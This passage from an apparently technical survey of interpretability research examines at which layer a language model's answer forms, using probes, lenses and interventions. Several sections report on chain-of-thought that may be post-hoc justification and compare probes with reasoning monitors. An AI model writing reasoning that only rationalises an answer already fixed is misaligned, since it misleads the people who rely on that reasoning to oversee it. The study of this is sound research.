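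In Jacopin's experiments on the small models, adding a feature for a new word at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme at the end. Jacopin searched for features that write a rhyming word, so the search could have missed a plan in some other form. However, replacing the complete state at every layer, which doesn't depend on finding the right features, also had almost no effect.

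Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning without clear backward planning in Qwen-3. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words before the ending changed too, but they did not suit the new rhyme any better. With the new features still in place, the models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. *What's the plan?* (2026) measures backward planning similarly, by removing the first line and checking whether the model still completes the second with a word from the intended rhyme family. If it does, the second line's earlier words must make that ending more likely.

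Over shorter distances, Qwen-3 does choose earlier words to fit later ones. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has active features for "accountant" before it writes "an". Removing such features made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying them by five made "an" more likely. The two smallest models always wrote "a".

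### Answers that precede the written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If a probe can predict the answer before the reasoning starts, the text may be a justification for a choice the model has already made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested for such early prediction in five models on four kinds of two-choice question. At the last token before the reasoning, linear probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

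A useful baseline for the probe is a predictor that always gives the correct answer and uses no information about the model. Gemma 2 9B answered 88% of questions about anachronisms correctly, so this baseline would have an AUROC of about 0.88 if the model's mistakes were evenly divided between the two answers. The probe reached 0.999, so it also predicted the model's mistakes. On logical deduction, the model was right 90% of the time and the probe reached 0.88, so it did no better than the baseline would.

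Pushing hidden states along the probe's direction changed answers more often than pushing them equally far in perpendicular directions. Cox and colleagues applied these pushes at every token the model wrote, rather than at the position where they had read the answer. This shows that the direction can affect an answer during the reasoning, but not that the answer was fixed beforehand. The answer was almost perfectly readable before the reasoning, but when they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, all five models changed more than half of their correct answers about anachronisms.

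*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On the mostly factual questions of the MMLU benchmark, probes could often read the final answer from the start of the reasoning. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes began near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. These successful probes combined hidden states from all positions so far, while linear probes limited to one position stayed near chance. This is another case where a poor score at one position doesn't mean the model lacks the information.

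Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with a monitor, a second language model that read only the reasoning. To discourage the monitor from solving the question itself, they asked it whether the text had indicated an answer and let it reply that none was apparent. The gap between probe and monitor therefore shows that the probed model had not yet stated its answer, but not that the answer was hard to predict from the question. A monitor allowed to solve easy MMLU questions might have closed much of the gap.

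For tasks that require many steps, a probe can recover the answer only late. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked models whether a digit occurred an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Their probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted, then rose above 90% at the last digit.

A probe may also respond to a word that the model is about to write, whether or not that word is the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles whose reasoning names several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate in 97% of cases, compared with 23% by guessing. A similar probe trained to find the final answer was right in 22% of cases, compared with 19% by guessing. The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion,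 with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens earlier to 86% one token earlier.

Han and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where a probe that pooled earlier positions decoded the final answer much better than it decoded the next candidate. Since the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed, the cause of the difference is unclear. Their method is still a useful control, because fitting a second probe to the next candidate shows whether an apparent decision could be just the next word.

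Some hidden states within the reasoning contain enough information to produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied hidden states from the reasoning into runs where the model answered without reasoning. On average, 17% of the copied states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Networks in which depth is time

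Unlike an ordinary transformer, Huginn-3.5B uses some of its layers more than once. Two layers process the text first, then a group of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers, called the coda, prepare the output. With 16 repetitions, the text passes through 68 layers, counting each repeat.

Like a reservoir, the repeated group updates its state by a fixed rule, but it receives the same processed text at every step instead of a new input. The only history its state can hold is therefore the earlier stages of the computation. The state starts as random noise, and the influence of that noise must fade for the answers to be reliable. The same condition defines echo states in a reservoir.

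Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate steps in Huginn's arithmetic. They used the logit lens and a coda lens, which runs the two coda layers before applying the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{CodaLens}(h) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Coda}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))).$$

Within the repeated group, the logit lens gave mostly numbers after each of the first three layers, but unrelated words such as "friendships" after the fourth. The coda lens gave almost no numbers after each of the first two layers and almost only numbers after the fourth. The fourth layer's output goes to the coda on the last repetition, so it has to be in a form the coda can use.

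A curve over all 68 layers therefore jumps up and down with every repetition, even though the computation may be progressing steadily. Comparing the same layer across repetitions avoids this. Because the coda lens runs later layers, it can also skip ahead, as the Geometric Lens does.

Lu and colleagues then followed the same layer over time on 67 questions that the model had answered correctly, such as $2 \times 3 + 1$. The intermediate result (here, 6) and the final answer (7) both rose quickly, and the final answer ranked higher from early on. If the model had worked step by step, the intermediate result should have become prominent first. In most examples, the order reversed at about the sixth repetition, which might mean that the model was reconsidering its answer. These results are weak evidence against hidden step-by-step reasoning, because the intermediate result could have been in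 a form that neither lens decodes.

The model's performance is consistent with this. On the GSM8K set of mathematical word problems, increasing the number of repetitions from 4 to 32 raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, and further repetitions did not improve it. When the model could write out its reasoning, it reached 24.9% under the same strict scoring.

Other models reason in hidden states at extra positions between the question and the answer, without writing any words there. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined one with six such positions on a two-step calculation with 50 possible values. Both the logit lens and linear probes recovered the intermediate value throughout these positions, before the model gave its answer. Step-by-step computation should produce this order, which Lu and colleagues had looked for in Huginn. A swap like the one between "spider" and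 "ant" could test whether the model computes its answer from the intermediate value.

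## Four meanings of the layer where a decision forms

The claim that a model decides at layer 20 can mean four things, and each requires a different experiment. Layer 20 might be where a readout first recovers the answer, where a lens's top answer stops changing, where an intervention can redirect the answer, or where the answer becomes hard to disturb.

### The definitions

All four criteria apply to the hidden state at one position, normally the one that produces the answer.

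- The *readable depth* is the first layer where a fitted linear readout recovers the answer to a stated accuracy, on a stated distribution of inputs.
- The *stable-lens depth* is the first layer from which a lens's top token never changes again.
- The *intervention range* is the set of layers where replacing a stated quantity with its value from another run makes the model give the answer that fits the new value.
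- The *robust depth* is the first layer from which no change below a stated size alters the answer.

The readable depth is defined for a set of texts, because a readout's accuracy has no meaning for a single text. The other three can vary from one run to the next.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses the stable-lens depth with the logit lens and expresses it as a fraction of the layers. In symbols, for a model with $L$ layers, it is

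$$\min\{\ell : \mathrm{top}(h_k) = \mathrm{top}(h_L)\ \text{for all}\ k \ge \ell\}.$$

The words "for all" matter because a token can rank first, lose its place and regain it later. Kongmanee therefore recorded both the layer where the right token first reached the top rank and the layer from which it stayed there. *PatchLens* also notes that a lens may never rank an intermediate result first, even if the model uses it.

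The robust depth rests on the assumption that a hidden state can settle into a region where small disturbances do not change the answer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier work that found such stable regions in the residual stream.

### One invented run

Suppose a 40-layer model answers yes-or-no questions, and its hidden state at the last position contains a number $d$ whose sign decides the answer. The model works as follows:

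- Layer 8 writes $d = 0.1$ if the answer is "yes" and $d = -0.1$ if it is "no".
- Layer 12 overwrites $d$ with a fresh copy of the same number from an earlier position.
- Layers 17 to 24 each double $d$, but never take it beyond +1 or −1.
- Layer 30 adds $3d$ to the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". Until then, the logit lens gives this difference as −1.

The table shows one run in which the answer is "yes". The swap replaces $d$ with its value from a "no" run at the same layer, and the push subtracts 0.3 from $d$.

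| After layer | $d$ | Logit lens's top answer | Answer after a swap | Answer after a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Absent | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8–11 | 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12–16 | 0.1 | No | No | No |
| 17 | 0.2 | No | No | No |
| 18–29 | 0.4, rising to 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 30–40 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A linear probe recovers the answer every time from layer 8, so the readable depth is 8. The intervention range for $d$ runs from layer 12 to layer 29. The robust depth is 18, because from that layer on, either the doubling restores $d$ after a push or $d$ is large enough to withstand one. The stable-lens depth is 30.

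Pushes also fail at layers 8 to 11, but only because layer 12 overwrites them. The definition of robust depth therefore requires pushes to fail at all later layers too. The stable-lens depth also depends on the lens. A tuned lens could rank "yes" first from layer 8, 22 layers before the logit lens does.

### Steps of a calculation in order

When an answer requires several steps, the result of each step can reach the top of a readout's ranking at a different depth. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and used the Jacobian lens to track 21, 42 and 49 at the last position. None appeared in roughly the first third of the network. All three then rose in the lens's ranking together, but 21 reached first place at about 71% of depth, 42 about eight percentage points later,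 and 49 only in the final layers.

The lens alone could give this order for reasons unrelated to the calculation, so the researchers also changed the hidden states directly. To replace 21 with another value, they averaged the hidden states over many prompts where the first sum had that value, subtracted the average for prompts where it was 21, and added the difference to the hidden state at a single layer. They did the same for 42 and 49.

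| Number | First place in the lens | Depth where replacing it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | About 71% | Around 71% |
| 42 | About 79% | Around 79% |
| 49 | Final layers | Last few layers |

Replacing 21 at earlier or later layers had no effect. Before 71% of depth, the hidden state presumably did not contain the sum in a form that later layers would use. After that point, the network had already used it.

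Swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that the network computes with these numbers rather than just pushing them towards the output. When the researchers swapped 42 for 63, the model answered 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, it answered 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen in directions that the lens does not cover.

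The two-step factual questions fit the same pattern. Swapping the intermediate concept works at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Choosing a single decision layer for such a question would hide this order, and a tuned lens often hides it too.

### Blended countries

The experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 mixtures of two countries' embeddings comes closest to measuring when a hidden state settles on one of two options. Let $h_\alpha$ be the hidden state for a mixture with a share $\alpha$ of country $A$ and $1-\alpha$ of country $B$, and let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the states for each country alone. The position of $h_\alpha$ between them is

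$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B \rVert^2}.$$

In early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about 38% of depth onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold.

An average $s$ of 0.5 at the threshold could mean that every hidden state lies halfway between the countries, or that half lie at one end and half at the other. In early layers, most values were near 0.5. About halfway through the network, most values for the part of the state along the two countries' lens directions were near 0 or 1, while many values for the rest of the state were still near 0.5. Deeper, the values for both parts had split into two groups.

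The jump is abrupt in $\alpha$ but not in depth. The researchers measured how much $\alpha$ must change for $s$ to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, a width that would be 0.8 if $s$ equalled $\alpha$. This width fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth, so the hidden state took about a fifth of the network's depth to settle.

The experiment does not directly measure the robust depth, because the researchers changed the input rather than the hidden state at later layers. It also shows how the model settles on a word's meaning, which is different from choosing an answer. A blend of two embeddings never occurs in ordinary use, so the model might handle real ambiguity, such as a word with two meanings, more gradually.

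### Right answers that later layers overturn

An answer can rank first at a middle layer but no longer rank first at the last layer. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) studied this with prompts that contain worked examples, some of them with wrong labels. Up to a certain depth, accuracy measured with the logit lens was only slightly lower with wrong examples than with right ones. The gap widened after a few critical layers. The paper places the critical layer where this gap first reaches half its final size.

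Stopping the model at an earlier layer therefore made it more accurate when the examples had wrong labels. In GPT-J, removing only the attention heads in the late layers had nearly the same effect as removing those layers entirely, while removing only the MLPs had a much smaller effect. The late heads apparently attend to the earlier examples and carry their wrong labels forward.

It is less clear whether the early correct prediction was a decision that the model later reversed. A language model's task is to continue the text, and after a series of wrong labels, another wrong label is a reasonable continuation. The early prediction may have been right only because information about the examples had not yet influenced it.

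*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found overturned answers on all its tasks. On most of its datasets, a model that stopped early did better than the full model when the context was misleading. At some settings, stopping early did not significantly reduce accuracy when the context was helpful.

Ordinary text contains reversals too. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied a tuned lens to a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. The true next token ranked first at one or more layers for 47% of the tokens, but the final output was right for only 39%. So the model lost the correct prediction for 8% of tokens, or about one in six of those the lens got right at any layer. Some of these early successes are probably luck, since a lens that usually predicts "the" in the first layers will sometimes be right.

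### A point of decision in multiple-choice questions

The best evidence for a single decision layer comes from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They gave four models four-option multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to rank the option labels at every layer. They define the hard decision layer as the layer where the average rank of the model's final choice improves most.

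This rank always ends at 1, so we can also calculate what share of the remaining improvement happened at that one layer (last column of the table).

| Model and questions | Layer | Accuracy just before | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy | Share of rank improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 99% |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 18 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 66% |
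| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 18 | 25% | 45% | 59% | 44% |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 23 | 29% | 41% | 32% | 48% |
| Granite, CommonsenseQA | 32 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 50% |

In Qwen, nearly all of the 100 questions must have switched at layer 25, because averaging over them would have smoothed out the curve if they had switched at different layers. The other models' curves have a large step followed by further change. The definition would also return a layer for a perfectly gradual process, because every improving curve has a steepest step.

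Qwen's answer may form before the abrupt step at layer 25, and the step may be where the network converts that answer into a letter that the unembedding can decode. In the invented run, the sign of $d$ similarly fixes the answer from layer 8 onward, but the logit lens is right only half the time before layer 30 and always right afterwards.

Two other findings fit this explanation. The layer did not change when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Qwen and Llama, and it was usually the same across subjects, as we would expect if this step only outputs the letter. The jump was also sharper when the labels were letters or ordinary digits than when they were Roman numerals. A linear probe on the layers just before the jump would be a good test. If it recovered the chosen option, the choice must have come before the letter.

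### The case for gradual refinement

Gupta and colleagues describe a slower process in four older models. Using a tuned lens, they found that the valid options for a multiple-choice question reached the top of the vocabulary ranking as a group, usually in the first half of the network. In the later layers of Pythia-6.9B, the leading option kept changing, with some bias towards A. These results are compatible with a late jump in accuracy, since the options can rise above all other tokens before the network ranks them in the right order.

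The depth at which a prediction appears also depends on the token. In answers such as "New York City", Gupta and colleagues found that the first token appeared at much deeper layers than the second and third. Punctuation and function words such as "the" appeared earlier than nouns and verbs. In *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" was the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer, while "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, became the top prediction only at the last layer. A single decision depth for a whole model would average over these differences.

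The top token can change suddenly even when the scores change gradually. If one token's lead over another rises from −0.95 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1 per layer, the top token changes exactly once, halfway through, although the lead grows by the same amount at that layer as at every other.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) measures changes in both the top token and the output distribution in models that run the same layers repeatedly. It defines the decision iteration as the first after which the top token never changes. It then sums the KL divergence between the output distributions of successive iterations and calculates the share that comes after the decision iteration. In three models, Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, this share was 73 to 88%. The top token settled early, and its lead over the runner-up kept growing afterward.

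The speed of settling varied between designs. On mathematical problems, the model LoopUS had settled 33% of tokens after one iteration and 96% after two. Huginn also started at 33%, but took 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations to reach 90%. Whether the top token settles suddenly or gradually therefore depends on the model, even when the measurement is the same.

### What the second half of a network adds

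If late layers only adjust probabilities, intervening on them should have little effect on the rest of the computation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B with ten math word problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers added. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later layers. Skipping one in the second half had a small effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. So the late layers seem to make useful adjustments that depend little on one another.

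They also looked for a link between difficulty and depth. Their depth score is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's influence $e_\ell$ on later positions:

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

The score did not rise with the difficulty of math problems or the number of steps in factual questions. A separate test on Llama 3.1 8B replaced the hidden state of one input token with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic problem, all the numbers, including those needed for later steps, mattered until about the middle of the network.

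This seems to conflict with the order of 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5, perhaps partly because the tests measure different things. The depth score measures only effects on later positions, while the arithmetic steps in Opus 4.5 appeared at the position that produced the answer. If attention brought all the numbers to that position by the middle of the network, erasing them at their original positions in later layers would have no effect, even if the calculation still took several more steps.

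The layer-skipping results are harder to reconcile, since a layer that computes 42 must depend on an earlier one that supplied 21. Llama and Opus may work differently. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use deeper layers for later steps, so the transformer architecture allows this.

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studies an artificial language for which the best possible prediction method is known. Each sentence starts from one abstract symbol. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols at the next level down, so after three rounds of expansion the sentence has 8 to 27 tokens. The transformer receives all but the last token, which it has to predict.

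A short stretch of the sentence can fit several rules by accident, so the inside-outside algorithm makes two passes. The inside pass works up from the tokens and calculates how likely each abstract symbol is to produce each stretch. The outside pass works back down and uses the rest of the sentence to reject symbols that fit only locally. Together, the passes give the exact probability of each possible last token.

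Transformers with 6 and 12 layers showed a matching division. By about the middle layer, linear probes could recover the most abstract symbol tested. Over the second half of the layers, a linear probe for the last token improved steadily until it reached the best possible loss. When every expansion produced exactly three symbols, the boundaries were fixed, so the network did not have to work them out. In that case, a 3-layer transformer added one level of the grammar per layer, and after layer $k$ a probe could predict the last token as well as the rules of the lowest $k$ levels allow.

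Gradual refinement can therefore be necessary computation. In Parley's experiments, 3-layer transformers never reached the best possible loss on sentences with varying structure, even with wider layers and long training. They needed more depth, even though the task's second pass looks like steady improvement of the prediction when viewed through a readout. Parley used probes without interventions, so the evidence shows that information appears in the order the algorithm would produce, but not that the network carries out those exact steps.

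The halfway point stayed in the middle when Parley doubled the number of layers from 6 to 12. Csordás and colleagues similarly fitted linear maps from the hidden states of a small Qwen 2.5 model to those of a larger one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. A percentage of depth is therefore more useful than a layer number for comparing models of different sizes.

### Choosing a criterion

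For early exiting, the relevant criterion is the stable-lens depth, measured with the lens that will produce the output. It shows how much computation a perfect stopping rule could save, but it is known only after the full run. A practical rule must predict from the current state whether the top token will change again. Ouro's gate stops 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the answer has settled, and LoopUS's stops 16.6 iterations after. If the application needs accurate probabilities and not just the top token, stopping at the stable-lens depth is too early.

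Someone who wants to correct an answer needs to know the intervention range of the quantity they plan to change. In the arithmetic example, replacing 21 at 79% of depth is too late to change the answer, but replacing 42 there works.

The readable depth is the relevant one for a monitor that has to predict an outcome before the model produces it, and it should be measured on the kind of text the monitor will encounter. Such a monitor can be useful even if the network never uses the directions it reads. The same idea applies to nonlinear readouts. Besides lens features, Liu and colleagues used hidden states to predict whether trivia answers were correct, with nonlinear classifiers called random forests. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy was 78%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common outcome and 73% for asking the model how confident it was.

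The robust depth matters to an engineer who wants to run later layers at lower precision, or to anyone who needs to know how late a disturbance can still change the answer. It depends heavily on the size of the disturbance. In the invented run, it is 18 for a push of 0.3, 19 for 0.5, and 30 for 0.7. It is 30 for the largest push because between layers 24 and 29 no further doubling restores $d$ before the model uses it.
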